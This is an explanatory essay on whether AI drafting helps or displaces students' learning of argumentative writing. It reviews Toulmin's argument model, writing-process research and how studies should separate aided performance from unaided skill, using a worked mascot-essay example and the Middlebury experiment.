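# Does AI drafting support or replace student learning in argumentative writing?

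## What argumentative writing demands and how AI help could teach or displace it

Argumentative writing takes a position on a disputed question and defends it with reasons and evidence. Schools and universities assign it partly to find out what students know, and partly because working out an argument on paper is supposed to train them to reason. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, students have been able to ask AI for an outline, a finished paragraph or an objection to answer. This is AI drafting, which produces text or structure for the essay, as distinct from AI feedback, which comments on text the student has already written.

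Whether AI drafting supports or replaces learning is a question about students' argumentative skill, meaning their ability to build a claim, support it, connect the evidence to it and answer objections without help. A better essay is not enough to show that this skill has improved, most obviously because the AI may have written the better parts.

There is a second reason, which would hold even without AI. Psychologists distinguish learning from performance. In *Learning Versus Performance*, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) define performance as the temporary changes in behavior or knowledge that can be measured during or just after practice, and learning as the relatively permanent changes that support retention and transfer. Retention means keeping a skill over weeks or years. Transfer, as Pan and Bjork (2020) explain it, means applying the skill to tasks that differ from those in training, such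 as when a writer uses what she learned on one essay in an essay on another topic.

People's performance during practice can be a poor guide to how much they have learned. Soderstrom and Bjork describe a 1969 experiment on ladder climbing in which one group rested more than it practiced and the other practiced more than it rested. The group that rested more climbed more rungs during training, but the other group had caught up by a later test, so the gap in training scores did not reflect a difference in learning. Much of the research in their review concerns motor skills and memory for words, which are quite different from essay writing. But AI drafting plausibly makes performance an even worse guide to learning, because AI does some of the student's writing, whereas the climbers did the whole task themselves. The quality of work done while AI is available (aided performance) therefore cannot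 replace a measure of how students do on a later task without AI (an unaided test).

### The parts of an argument

The Hechinger Report, an American education news outlet, describes a classroom pilot with ChatGPT in *How AI can teach kids to write not just cheat*. The Hechinger Report gives one of the assignments: some people want a new school mascot, some want to keep the old one, what do you think? Suppose a ninth-grader in a former mining town, whose school teams are the Miners, hands in this:

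> Our school should replace the Miner as its mascot. The mine closed in 1961, and in the student council's poll last fall, most students could not say why we are the Miners. A mascot should stand for the people who wear it. Some people say a change would insult the families who worked underground, but the town museum already honors those families by name. So unless new uniforms would cost more than the sports budget allows, we should probably vote on a new mascot this spring.

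Much of the vocabulary for analyzing an argumentative paragraph comes from the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who published *The Uses of Argument* in 1958. In *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*, Verheij (2009) reviews the six elements of Toulmin's model, several of which answer a question a skeptical listener might ask.

The claim is the assertion the writer has to justify, here that the school should replace the Miner. The grounds, which Toulmin called data, answer the question "What have you got to go on?" In the mascot essay, they are the closed mine and the poll. The warrant answers "How do you get there?" by explaining why the evidence supports the claim. Here it is the third sentence, which says that a mascot should stand for the people who wear it. In Toulmin's own example, Harry was born in Bermuda, so he is presumably a British subject. The warrant is the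 general rule that people born in Bermuda are British subjects.

If someone doubts the warrant, the writer needs backing for it. Harry's advocate can cite the nationality statutes, but the ninth-grader has no statute and would have to argue about what mascots are for, which is much harder. The qualifier ("probably") shows how strongly the grounds and the warrant together support the claim.

The sixth element, "rebuttal," causes confusion because writing classes usually use the word differently from Toulmin. His rebuttal is a condition of exception, a circumstance in which the conclusion would fail even though the warrant is generally sound. The clause about the cost of uniforms states one. In a writing class, a rebuttal is usually the writer's reply to an opponent. In that sense, the sentence about the museum is the rebuttal, and the objection about the mining families is the counterargument.

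The warrant is the easiest of these parts to leave out. The paragraph in the mascot essay would still read smoothly without its third sentence, because most readers fill the gap without noticing. The warrant is also easy to misunderstand. Toulmin insisted that warrants are rules or licences for drawing a conclusion, not further information, and *Toulmin's Warrants* (2002) argues that people who adopted his scheme have often distorted the idea. A second poll would give the student more grounds, but it would not move a reader who believes that a mascot should preserve the town's history. That reader can accept every fact in the essay and still reject the claim, because he works from another warrant. A student who cannot see that the disagreement about the Miner is over warrants will go on collecting facts.

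Toulmin developed his model while disputing formal logic with other philosophers, not for use in schools. American debate teachers adopted his diagram in the 1960s. The diagram shows the parts of an argument, not how good they are. An essay can contain all six parts and still rest on weak evidence, such as a poll of one homeroom.

### What a writer does while writing

Toulmin's parts belong to the finished text. The standard starting point for studying how people produce that text is a model that Linda Flower and John Hayes developed around 1980, largely by asking people to think aloud as they wrote. They divided writing into planning (setting goals, finding ideas and ordering them), drafting, which they called translating, and reviewing. Writers move back and forth among these. The ninth-grader may be halfway through a sentence about the poll when she realizes that her grandfather would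 object to the whole idea, and she returns to planning.

In *Modeling and Remodeling Writing* (2012), Hayes listed the split into interacting subprocesses and the importance of the text produced so far among the lasting features of the Flower and Hayes model. Because the text already on the page shapes what the writer does next, a pasted AI paragraph also affects the writing that follows it. Flower and Hayes learned little about how writers form sentences, which is what chatbots do most readily. Their think-aloud method captures only what writers are conscious of, and people are mostly unaware of how they form sentences.

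Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia asked how inexperienced writers manage to write as well as they do when they seem to plan so little. Their answer was a shortcut they named knowledge telling. The writer takes cues from the assignment (mascot, change) and the type of text (an opinion needs reasons). She uses them to search her memory, checks that what comes back is on topic, and writes it down. The new sentence then supplies the next cue. On a familiar topic, the result can be coherent because the memories were already organized.

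Knowledge transforming is slower. The writer has to work out what is true or consistent while also working out what will persuade the reader, and trying to solve one problem often raises the other. The ninth-grader wants to satisfy the mining families, which is a problem about readers. She looks for something that already honors them and remembers the museum, which makes her wonder whether the Miner could stay in the gym as a mural. Her claim has changed while writing, and she now wants to take the Miner off the uniforms but keep him on the gym wall.

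Bereiter, Burtis and Scardamalia (1988), in *Cognitive Operations in Constructing Main Points in Written Composition*, looked for the two processes by having six adults and 36 children from grades 4, 6 and 8 think aloud while planning an argument essay on whether children should choose their own school subjects. Raters sorted the main points into three levels. The lowest was a bare yes or no. The middle was a qualified answer, such as yes in high school but not before. The highest was a distinct idea that could support an essay, such as "The degree of choice should increase with age".

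Writers at the bottom level stated their main point after a median of about 15 seconds, while the others took more than six minutes. The researchers counted six kinds of planning move, including deliberately searching for a main point, narrowing the topic, choosing a structure and checking whether the ideas fit together. Writers at the bottom level used an average of 0.17 of the six, compared with 4.75 for those at the top.

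The gaps are large, but only four people reached the top level, and all four were adults, who differed from the children in many other ways. Within age groups, planning moves still correlated with the level of the main point, though less strongly (0.49). The study cannot show that making children perform the moves would have raised the level of their main points. It does make it plausible that a good main point takes writers minutes of effort to construct.

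### What an AI outline, paragraph or counterargument takes over

With those minutes in view, consider what happens when the ninth-grader opens a chatbot.

She might ask the AI for an outline and get a thesis (the Miner no longer represents our students), two reasons (the mine is gone, school spirit is low), an objection (tradition) and a conclusion (hold a vote). The AI has then done most of the planning by picking the main point, narrowing the topic and choosing a structure, all moves that Bereiter and colleagues counted as signs of knowledge transforming. She still has real work to do in finding the poll, writing the sentences and supplying the warrant, since the thesis leaves open why a mascot has to represent the students. But she can also use each heading as a cue for searching memory, so she may end up doing knowledge telling within a structure that looks like the product of knowledge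 transforming.

When a chatbot drafts a paragraph, it also does the planning for that paragraph. Suppose it writes that a mascot should unite students around a shared identity, and that the Miner, a relic of a vanished industry, cannot. The first half of that sentence is the warrant, but the student may never notice that the argument needed one. Only the reviewing is left to her. She could check the facts, ask whether she believes the reasoning, and add the poll, which the AI could not have known about, but the paragraph will look finished even if she does none of this.

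An AI that supplies a counterargument takes over a smaller part of the student's work, imagining a reader who disagrees. Many writers show myside bias, the tendency to give reasons for their own position and neglect reasons against it. If the AI offers only the objection (alumni are attached to the Miner), the student still has to judge whether it is serious, answer it, and decide whether to qualify her claim. If the AI also offers the answer, she can paste in both without doing any of this. Timing matters too, because an objection to her finished draft is close to AI feedback, while the same objection at the outset becomes part of her plan.

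The amount of AI text in an essay is a poor guide to what thinking the student skipped. A five-line outline from an AI can replace more of her thinking than a long AI-written paragraph that she takes apart and rewrites.

Developers can also design a tool to leave some of the work to the writer. In *AI in the Writing Process*, Siddiqui, Feliciano and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 90 undergraduates, recruited online, to write a source-based argument about advertising with a chat assistant, with no AI, or with Script&Shift, a tool that offers separate AI helpers for brainstorming, elaboration and feedback. Both AI tools ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two raters checked the essays for signs of knowledge transforming. Script&Shift essays contained more analysis, meaning inferences that went beyond the sources, than essays from either other group, and more evaluation of the sources than the chat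 essays. The three groups did not differ clearly in the raters' scores for overall quality.

The finding suggests that the form of the help matters, but the raters coded only the final text, where an inference counts as knowledge transforming whether the student or Claude made it. The students' own reports don't settle who did the work. On a seven-point scale, chat users rated their sense of control at 3.34, against 6.59 for Script&Shift users and 5.83 for students writing alone. Yet both AI groups agreed about equally, at around 6, that the AI had not replaced their writing. These results also cover only a single aided essay.

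### The case that AI text teaches

One optimistic account of AI help starts from ordinary teaching practice. A worked example is a problem with its solution written out step by step. A beginner in algebra who studies one can focus on why each step follows instead of spending all her attention on finding the next step. Writing teachers use model essays in a similar way. A student who has never seen a good warrant may need to read several before she can write one, and telling her to "explain your evidence" will not teach her how.

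Cognitive load theory holds that attention is limited. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (Delikoura, Fung and Hui, 2025) summarizes how the theory divides mental effort. Some effort comes from the difficulty of the material, and some, the extraneous load, comes from how it is presented. The useful part, the germane load, goes into building new knowledge into long-term memory. By this reasoning, if an AI paragraph spares the ninth-grader the struggle with a blank page, she has more attention left for seeing how the evidence about the poll connects to the claim.

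Sarah Levine, an education professor at Stanford whose team ran the ChatGPT pilot, offers a version of this account. She told The Hechinger Report that students now get from AI what expert writers already have, "a big bank of examples that they can draw ...". Some classroom evidence suggests that students can use it that way. Beck, Mah and colleagues, in *How do students use ChatGPT as a writing support?*, watched screen recordings of high school students writing arguments on topics like school mascots. While planning and drafting, the students mostly asked for ideas and then built on them. They also compared ChatGPT's prose with their own, which helped them notice what was distinctive in their writing. Noticing a choice is a plausible first step toward making it deliberately, but the recordings don't measure what the students could do a month later.

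An AI draft is only loosely analogous to a worked example. A teacher normally shows a worked example and then sets a different problem, as when students read a model essay about school uniforms before writing about the mascot. If a student assigned to write about the mascot gets an AI paragraph about the mascot, she has the answer to the problem she was supposed to solve. She can study it as a model, but the assignment no longer gives her any reason to.

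Scaffolding raises a similar difficulty. A scaffold is help that lets a learner do a task she can't yet do alone, and the helper withdraws it as her skill grows. For example, an AI could give a student a full outline for her first essay, only headings for the second and nothing for the third. Supplying a full outline every time isn't scaffolding, however good the outlines are. Someone has to plan the withdrawal, and students with a deadline are unlikely to do so themselves.

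University writing centers have dealt with this problem among human tutors for decades. *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought* (2026) recounts how, after the 1970s, they moved toward sessions centered on the writer and the process, and developed ways of collaborating that answered worries about plagiarism and about whose essay it was. The paper proposes the centers as a precedent for AI tools, which otherwise risk becoming "fix-it shops". The precedent is useful because it shows that tutors can give students substantial help without writing the essay for them.

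### The case that AI text displaces practice

On the pessimistic account, students learn to argue by doing the work that AI takes over. This account draws on three lines of research, none of which began with the study of essays.

The generation effect is the best known. People remember material better when they produce it themselves than when they read it. In the classic design, one group reads word pairs such as *rapid–fast*, while another sees *rapid–f* and must supply the second word. The second group later recalls more. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2025) starts from this literature, which goes back to 1978, in explaining why AI might impair learning. Applied to the mascot essay, the effect implies that a student who worked out for herself what mascots are for will remember that reasoning better than one who read it in a chat window.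 The extension to skill is less secure, because a student who remembers a warrant about mascots may still be unable to produce one about lunchtime phone bans.

Cognitive offloading, the second line, means handing mental work to a tool. People do it all the time, mostly without harm, as when they use a spellchecker. It becomes a problem for learning when the tool does the work that the assignment was meant to practice. Delikoura and colleagues, using the same terms as the optimists, argue that a chatbot cuts extraneous load but that its convenience may also cut germane load, because learners no longer need to stop and think. This argument is theoretical, and they make it before turning to the 70 empirical studies in their review. Both sides accept that AI text saves effort, but they disagree about which effort it saves.

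The third line concerns useful difficulty. Bjork and Yan (2016) use the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that make practice harder but improve long-term learning, because they draw learners into deeper and more effortful processing. Their examples are spreading practice out over time, varying what the learner practices to increase interference, and testing oneself instead of rereading. Facing a blank page is not among them, so counting it as a desirable difficulty is an inference. That inference is reasonable for a student who struggles for ten minutes and then finds an objection to her own view, but much less so for one who gives up after ten minutes. The pessimists have to concede that difficulty teaches nothing when it leads to no processing.

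### What each account predicts

Both accounts are consistent with a student writing a better essay while using AI. They differ on how well the same student would later write alone, say a month later, on whether the school should ban phones at lunch.

If AI-supplied text teaches, students who had AI help with the mascot essay should now write better than classmates who wrote it alone, and the gain should appear in whatever the AI supplied. A student who studied AI counterarguments should think of the classmate who needs to call home. One who studied AI paragraphs should explain why a quiet lunchroom is worth having instead of just reporting that phones are noisy. If the supplied text displaces practice, the students who had help should do worse than those classmates, and in the same places. Their essays would have a claim and grounds but no warrant, because the AI had supplied the warrant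 before.

Contractor and Reyes predicted the pessimistic pattern in their April 2025 plan for an experiment at Middlebury College, an American liberal arts college. They expected access to AI to improve students' written analysis of an unfamiliar subject, such as blockchain or gene editing, but to lower their scores on a quiz straight afterwards and worsen their writing without AI a week later. The second piece of writing is on the same subject as the first, so it tests what students retained about that subject more than whether they can argue about a new one.

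On the optimistic account, weak writers should gain the most, because they lack a mental stock of good arguments and starting from a blank page takes up more of their attention. Strong writers should gain little, because the model text shows them what they can already do, and reading it may get in the way.

The pessimistic account can support the opposite conclusion, and the second experiment by Bereiter and colleagues helps explain why. They had 32 fifth-graders and 32 eleventh-graders write a page about an occupation that people do not appreciate enough. Later, without the essay in front of them, students judged a statement that supposedly captured their main point. Some statements were deliberately skewed to replace the main point with a side issue. Seven of the eight fifth-graders who saw only a skewed statement judged it clearer than their own essay, compared with one of the eight eleventh-graders.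 The groups are tiny, and a child may hesitate to contradict an adult's summary. Still, the researchers argue persuasively that a writer who never deliberately settled on a main point has nothing to check the statement against.

A weak writer cannot easily tell whether an AI paragraph makes her argument or a similar one, so she is the most likely to accept it whole. Accepting AI output that she should have checked, changed or written herself is over-reliance, and it would take the most practice away from the students who need it most. A strong writer is better able to treat the same paragraph as raw material. She may lose some practice too, but she has less left to learn from writing another essay.

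Bereiter and colleagues assumed that novices can do knowledge transforming, but only under conditions that help them do it. AI could provide such a condition by raising an objection that makes a weak writer rethink her claim, but it could also write a paragraph that lets her skip the rethinking. A class can easily include students who use AI in each of these ways, in which case the class average may show no effect.

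## How a study can tell a better essay from a better writer

The two accounts disagree about how students write once they no longer have AI, so a study has to measure that. The following example and its numbers are invented. A school splits its ninth-graders into two groups for the mascot essay. Students in the AI group may have a chatbot write outlines, paragraphs and counterarguments, while students in the solo group write alone. Two weeks later, both groups write an essay without AI about banning phones at lunch. Graders mark both essays out of 100.

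| | Mascot essay (AI group has AI) | Phone essay (nobody has AI) |
|---|---|---|
| AI group | 72 | 54 |
| Solo group | 60 | 58 |
| Difference | +12 | −4 |

If the researchers stop after the mascot essay, they will correctly report that AI raised essay marks by 12 points, but they will miss that the AI group's later writing scored 4 points lower than the solo group's.

The chatbot earned part of the AI group's 72 on the first essay, and the phone ban may be a harder topic, so the fall to 54 does not mean that the students lost 18 points' worth of skill. The 4-point gap on the phone essay shows that the AI group did worse than the solo group, but not that AI made anyone a worse writer than before. If both groups would have averaged 50 on that essay before the experiment, the AI group improved by 4 points and the solo group by 8. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026),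 which sets out a plan for testing what people learn from AI fact-checking tools, likewise explains that a lower score on a delayed test is a loss relative to the comparison group and may or may not be a decline.

In *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025) criticize research on AI in education for often treating performance as if it were learning. Their main example is a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) by Deng and colleagues, which set out to measure ChatGPT's effect on "student learning" but reported a gain of about 0.7 standard deviations in "academic performance". Yan and colleagues think this gain probably reflects immediate success at the task. *The Wrong Test* (2026), a blog post on assessment, relays a breakdown that makes this plausible. Of the 51 studies behind the performance estimate,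 nine let students use ChatGPT during the assessment, nine clearly prohibited it, and 33 did not report whether it was allowed. Some of those 33 may have banned it without reporting the ban, but readers can't tell which.

### What each precaution rules out

Suppose the school had let its ninth-graders choose their group. Those who find writing hardest might have chosen the chatbot, and they could have scored 4 points lower on the phone essay even if the chatbot had no effect on them. Random assignment prevents this. The groups can still differ by chance, but chance matters less as the groups grow. Random assignment also balances traits that nobody thought to measure, such as how much students read at home. Researchers who compare existing classes (a quasi-experiment) don't have random assignment, so they must argue that the classes were similar at the start.

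A baseline essay, which everyone writes alone before the experiment, shows whether random assignment put stronger writers in one group. Researchers can then adjust for that imbalance. They can also use the baseline to measure whether students improved, but only if the first and last topics are equally hard. One way to balance the difficulty is to have half of each group write about uniforms first and phones last, and the other half do the reverse.

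A study has to make sure that students actually take the final test without help, rather than rely on instructions alone. In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) blocked copying and pasting during the final test in their cover-letter experiments, but 2.9 percent of participants still admitted to using outside resources. A student at home can also retype a chatbot's paragraph from her phone, so a supervised room is safer.

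If the final essay were about the mascot again, the AI group could do well by remembering the chatbot's reasons. A new topic prevents this, but new topics vary in how much they resemble the old one. Trattner sorts test items by their distance from the practice items. Near items resemble the practice items in subject and in the kind of evidence they need, intermediate items share the subject but need different evidence, and far items require the same strategy in a different subject. After the mascot essay, an essay on the school colors would be near, one on later school start times would be intermediate because it needs evidence from sleep research, and one on whether sixteen-year-olds should vote would be far. Researchers also need more than one final topic, since a group that does badly on the phone essay may just know less about phone bans.

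Delaying the test guards against effects that fade. Right after practice, a student can still remember the chatbot's paragraph and imitate it. She may also be annoyed at having lost the tool. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found that people did worse on mathematics and reading problems immediately after brief AI help than people who had worked without it. That could reflect a real gap in skill or a passing mood, and only a later test could show which. Trattner suggests waiting 7 to 14 days, with longer follow-ups for tools that people use repeatedly, as students use chatbots.

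When a study waits to test students, some don't come back. If the AI group's weakest writers skip the later essay, the group's average rises for a reason unrelated to learning. Researchers who need 100 finished essays and expect 80 percent of students to return should recruit 125 and still check which students dropped out of each group.

AI drafting is fast, so the groups in a study may differ in how long they practice. If the AI group finishes the mascot essay in 15 minutes and the solo group takes 40, the 4-point loss may be due only to the shorter practice time. Holding time equal removes that explanation, but it also removes one of the main effects of AI outside a laboratory, letting students finish early. Contractor and Reyes distinguish AI's effect on how long students work from its effect on how much they learn in a given time. They gave both groups at Middlebury the same time limit,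 which isolates the second effect. A principal deciding whether to allow chatbots for homework needs to know about both.

What the comparison group does matters just as much. Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026), in *Color Me Confounded*, re-examined the studies in two ChatGPT meta-analyses, including the one by Deng and colleagues, to check whether the groups had the same teaching methods, practice with the kind of task in the final test, and time. Where the ChatGPT group did better, the groups often also differed in one of these, or the study gave too little detail to tell. Weidlich, Gašević and Drachsler (2025), in *ChatGPT in education. An effect in search of a cause*, had earlier set three minimum conditions for interpreting such an effect: a study must describe exactly what the AI group did, describe what the control group did, and use a valid measure of learning. Only a small minority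 of the studies they audited met all three.

Lawson and colleagues count it as a mismatch when one group can look things up with ChatGPT and the other gets no help, since any help might have produced the same gain. The invented school's design is flawed by that standard, because its solo group gets no help. The standard seems too strict for the question here, since a teacher choosing between AI drafting and students writing alone wants that comparison. But she can't conclude from it that AI helped in a way that a classmate or a book of model essays would not have.

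Graders who know which students had AI may let their expectations affect the marks, so researchers don't tell them. This works well for essays written without AI, but a grader may recognize the AI-aided ones by their style. Even graders who don't know who had AI may reward smooth sentences and overlook a missing warrant. A study of argumentative writing therefore needs separate marks for the claim, the evidence, the warrants and the replies to objections, alongside any overall mark.

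### Being offered AI and using it

Some students in the AI group will ignore the chatbot, and some in the solo group will secretly consult one. Researchers can detect this with proctors, questionnaires and chat logs. Logs are the most reliable record of what students asked. In Contractor and Reyes's study, logs showed that 29 percent of the students allowed to use AI had it draft text, but only 17 percent reported doing so.

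Dropping students from the AI group because they didn't use AI undoes the random assignment. Suppose 30 of the 100 students in that group never open the chatbot, mostly because they are confident writers. Without them, the group's average falls even if AI has no effect. The solo group also includes confident writers who would have ignored a chatbot, but researchers can't identify them because those students were never offered one.

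Intention-to-treat analysis compares all the students assigned to use AI with all those assigned to work alone, whether or not they followed the assignment. This estimates the effect of offering AI, which is useful because schools control whether to offer it. It understates the effect of using AI because the average includes students who were offered it but never used it.

Researchers can estimate the effect of using AI by dividing the intention-to-treat effect by the difference in use between the groups. If 70 percent of the AI group used the chatbot and nobody in the solo group did, an average loss of 4 points across the AI group implies a loss of about 5.7 points for the users (4 ÷ 0.7). If 20 percent of the solo group used it anyway, the difference in use is 50 percentage points and the estimated loss is 8 points (4 ÷ 0.5). The estimate applies to students who would use AI if offered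 it but not otherwise. It also assumes that the offer had no effect on students whose AI use it didn't change, which would be false if, say, those who declined felt foolish and stopped trying. At Middlebury, where about 70 percent of the students with permission used AI, Contractor and Reyes estimated the effect on the immediate quiz at 0.28 standard deviations for access and 0.41 for use. Anyone comparing studies has to check whether each one reports the effect of access or of use.

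### Why heavy users and light users are a poor comparison

Researchers who have chat logs often compare the heaviest AI users in the AI group with the lightest. Random assignment doesn't protect this comparison from bias, because students chose how much to use the chatbot.

Suppose weaker writers, who would average 48 on the phone essay regardless, have the chatbot write nearly everything, while stronger writers, who would average 62, barely use it. The heavy users will finish 14 points behind even if the chatbot neither helped nor hindered their learning. The bias can also favor heavy users, if the keenest students use the chatbot most. Adjusting for a baseline essay removes the differences that essay captured, but not the effects of a deadline or a bad week at home. Difficulty can also lead students to use the chatbot. A student who gets stuck on her counterargument asks for help, and she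 still has the same weakness two weeks later.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) had people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could request help from AI. The researchers varied the cost of a request, and people asked for more help when it cost less. Because the researchers set the cost, comparing later scores between people with low-cost and high-cost help would be a fair test of how easier access to help affects later performance. They also found that people who requested help did worse once it was gone than people who hadn't. Since people chose whether to ask, this comparison alone can't show that asking harmed anyone.

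The researchers also predicted people's later unaided scores from their scores with AI, and the predictions were too high. A teacher who plans the next unit from AI-aided essays could easily overestimate what students can do on their own in the same way.

Comparing kinds of AI use raises the same difficulty as comparing amounts. Contractor and Reyes contrast students who had AI explain things (augmentation) with students who had it do the writing (automation), but the students chose how to use it. To learn the effect of each kind of use, researchers would have to assign it, for example by giving one group a chatbot that only explains and another a chatbot that also drafts.

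### Practicing with AI, testing with AI

Some teachers will object that the unaided test is the wrong one, because students will have AI for the rest of their lives. A crossed design meets the objection by testing both ways. Researchers randomly assign students to practice with or without AI. They then randomly assign half of each group to write the final essay with AI and the other half to write it without. Two more invented numbers complete the example:

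| | Phone essay without AI | Phone essay with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Practiced with AI | 54 | 76 |
| Practiced alone | 58 | 70 |
| Difference | −4 | +6 |

In this imaginary school, practicing with AI left students worse at arguing alone but better at producing an essay with AI. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what the school wants from essay writing. If the researchers had given everyone AI in the final test, they would have found only the gain of 6, and the school would not have known about the loss.

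Across the rows, AI adds 22 points for students who practiced with it and 12 for those who practiced alone. Of the extra 10 points, 4 come from weaker writing without AI and 6 from better work with it, so the full 10 points shouldn't be read as dependence. Trattner warns against the same mistake with the "tool-removal cost", the difference between people's scores with and without the tool after practice. It measures what the tool contributes at that moment, so a student can have a high tool-removal cost and still have learned plenty.

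Trattner's own protocol for fact-checking is close to a crossed design. People are randomly assigned to different kinds of practice. Those who practiced with AI are then randomly assigned to judge new claims with or without it, and everyone takes a delayed test without AI. Because the intermediate round is itself practice, anyone who uses AI in it gets more help, so Trattner proposes randomly assigning some people to skip that round. A researcher who had students write one essay with AI and another without it the next day would face the same problem.

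Researchers can add a group that only reads to find out where an effect comes from, which neither half of the crossed design explains. These students study a finished essay about the mascot and write nothing. Lira and colleagues used such a group in one of their cover-letter experiments. If AI drafting teaches by supplying examples, the readers should do about as well on the phone essay as the students who worked with the chatbot, and better than the solo group. If students learn by writing, the solo group should do better than both. If the chatbot group did better than the readers, that would suggest that something in the exchange itself helped, such as asking for a second objection or rewriting a paragraph that sounded wrong.

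A group that does no practice also helps. Trattner gives a hypothetical case in which people later judge 70 percent of claims correctly after practicing with AI, 70 percent after practicing without it and 60 percent after an unrelated activity. Practice with AI is then as good as practice without it and ten points better than none. Without the third group, a tie between the first two could equally mean that nobody learned anything. That is a real possibility in essay research, where the practice is often a single essay.

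### How many students it takes

Essay marks vary a lot from student to student. If the standard deviation in the invented school is 20 points, the gain of 12 on the mascot essay is 0.6 standard deviations, and the loss of 4 on the phone essay is 0.2. By convention, researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect and accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when there is none. The number of students they need in each group is then roughly

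2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (effect in standard deviations)²

where 1.96 comes from the 5 percent and 0.84 from the 80 percent. For the gain of 12, the formula gives about 44 students per group. For the loss of 4, it gives about 390. An effect a third of the size takes nine times as many students.

If the school has 50 students in each group, the researchers have about an 85 percent chance of detecting the gain and about a 17 percent chance of detecting the loss. They will most likely report that AI improved the essays and had no significant effect on later unaided writing, which will wrongly reassure many readers. To show that AI does no meaningful harm, researchers have to state in advance the largest loss they would consider negligible, then show that the plausible range for the true effect excludes any larger loss. If journals also prefer significant results, the gains will be published more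 often than the losses.

A study needs fewer students if it adjusts for their marks on a baseline essay. If those marks correlate at 0.6 with final marks, the number needed falls from 390 to about 250.

Assigning whole classes makes it much bigger. Schools often have little choice, since a teacher can't easily run two versions of a lesson in one room, but students in the same class share a teacher and a timetable, and their marks resemble each other as a result. The intraclass correlation measures this resemblance as the share of the variation in marks that lies between classes. It is 0 if classes differ no more than random groups of students would, and 1 if everyone in a class gets the same mark. The design effect is the factor by which this resemblance raises the number of students needed. For classes of 25 and an intraclass correlation of 0.15, it is

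1 + (25 − 1) × 0.15 = 4.6

Two hundred students in eight such classes therefore provide about as much information as 43 students assigned individually (200 ÷ 4.6). Detecting a loss of 0.2 standard deviations would require about 1,800 students per group, or 72 classes, instead of 390 students.

Enlarging the eight classes would barely help, because eight classes of any size provide no more information than about 53 individually assigned students (8 ÷ 0.15). Only adding classes would raise that limit. With just one class using AI and one working without it, researchers cannot separate the effect of AI from the effect of the teacher or the time of day.

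Assigning students individually within each class avoids the penalty, but students in different groups can share their work. If the ninth-grader shows her chatbot's best objection to a friend in the solo group, the friend has received some of the treatment too, and the difference between the groups shrinks.

Few research teams can afford every precaution at once, so most studies answer some questions about AI drafting and leave others open:

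| Design | Question it can answer | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Essays with and without AI, no later test | Does AI improve the essay? | Do the students write better alone? |
| One class, before and after a term with AI | Did these students improve? | Would they have improved as much without AI? |
| Existing classes with and without AI, then an unaided test | Do the classes now write differently? | Is the cause AI, the teacher or a head start? |
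| Random assignment, unaided test straight afterwards | What can students do alone right after practice? | Does the difference last? |
| Random assignment, delayed unaided test on the same topic | What have students retained about the topic? | Can they argue about something else? |
| Random assignment, delayed unaided test on a new topic | Does practice with AI change argumentative skill, compared with the other group's practice? | Do students get better at using AI? |
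| Crossed design | How does practice with AI affect writing alone, and how does it affect writing with AI? | Which part of the help matters? |
| Random assignment with an added group that only reads a model text | Does reading a finished text account for the effect? | What happens over many essays? |
| Heavy and light AI users within one group | Who uses AI most, and how do they write later? | Did the AI use cause the difference? |
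| Writing logs and screen recordings | What do students do with AI text? | What do they learn from it? |

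## Experiments that later take the AI away

Few experiments on essay writing let students use AI, take it away and then test them again. Contractor and Reyes ran one at Middlebury College in spring 2025. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing and write an analytical essay of about 500 words on the topic. Students in the AI group had a ChatGPT account already open on their computers. The other students had Google, Wikipedia and the library's website, so the experiment compares AI with ordinary web research.

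All the students then took a five-question test on their topic without AI or any other resource. About a week later, 97 percent of them came back for a ten-question test and a 20-minute essay, again with no resources. Contractor and Reyes hadn't told them more tests were coming, and no student reported studying in between.

### What the Middlebury students remembered

On the first test, the AI group scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher than the comparison group, which averaged 56.3 percent. A week later, the lead was 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) over an average of 50.0 percent, and it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.068; the usual threshold is 0.05). On both tests, the lead was less than half a question per student.

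Contractor and Reyes's estimate of how much of the gain lasted fell from about 110 percent in their March draft to 76 percent in July and 54 percent (3.9 ÷ 7.2) in October 2026. The March figure appears to be based on standard deviations instead of percentage points, and by that method the October figure would be 75 percent. I would not rely on any of these percentages, because the two tests differed in length and difficulty.

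Students in the AI group were 9.6 percentage points more likely to admit using forbidden help on the first test, which complicates its result. When Contractor and Reyes exclude everyone who admitted this, the gain falls from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. Excluding students after the fact can also distort the comparison, and the other adjustments they tried give gains between 0.21 and 0.27. Nobody broke the rules on the test a week later, so the AI group's smaller lead on that test is easier to trust.

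Because only about 70 percent of the students allowed to use AI did so, the gain per user is about 0.4 standard deviations (0.28 ÷ 0.70, or 0.27 ÷ 0.68 with the July figures). This assumes that permission alone had no effect on the other 30 percent, which seems reasonable for the learning phase, when they could read the same websites as everyone else. The assumption is less reasonable for the first test, because a student who never opened ChatGPT may still have felt freer to look up an answer.

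In July, Contractor and Reyes found that students in the lowest quarter by SAT score gained 0.06 standard deviations on the first test, compared with 0.40 in the second-highest quarter. This is the opposite of the optimistic prediction that weaker students gain most from AI help. However, each quarter contains only about 40 students, and the test measured knowledge of the topic, not writing. Middlebury's lowest quarter also averaged 1185 on the SAT, around the 75th percentile of test-takers, so the experiment included few students who were weak by national standards.

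### What happened to their essays

Three or four graders with a master's degree or doctorate scored each essay from 0 to 10 without knowing who had used AI. A language model scored the essays too, and the main results average the two. The essay findings changed more between versions than the test findings did:

| AI group's lead over the comparison group | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
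| Test right afterwards (percentage points) | 6.7† | 7.2† |
| Test a week later (percentage points) | 5.1† | 3.9 |
| Aided essay, overall (points out of 10) | 0.25 | 0.45† |
| Unaided essay a week later, overall | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Unaided essay, style and clarity | 0.41† | 0.38† |
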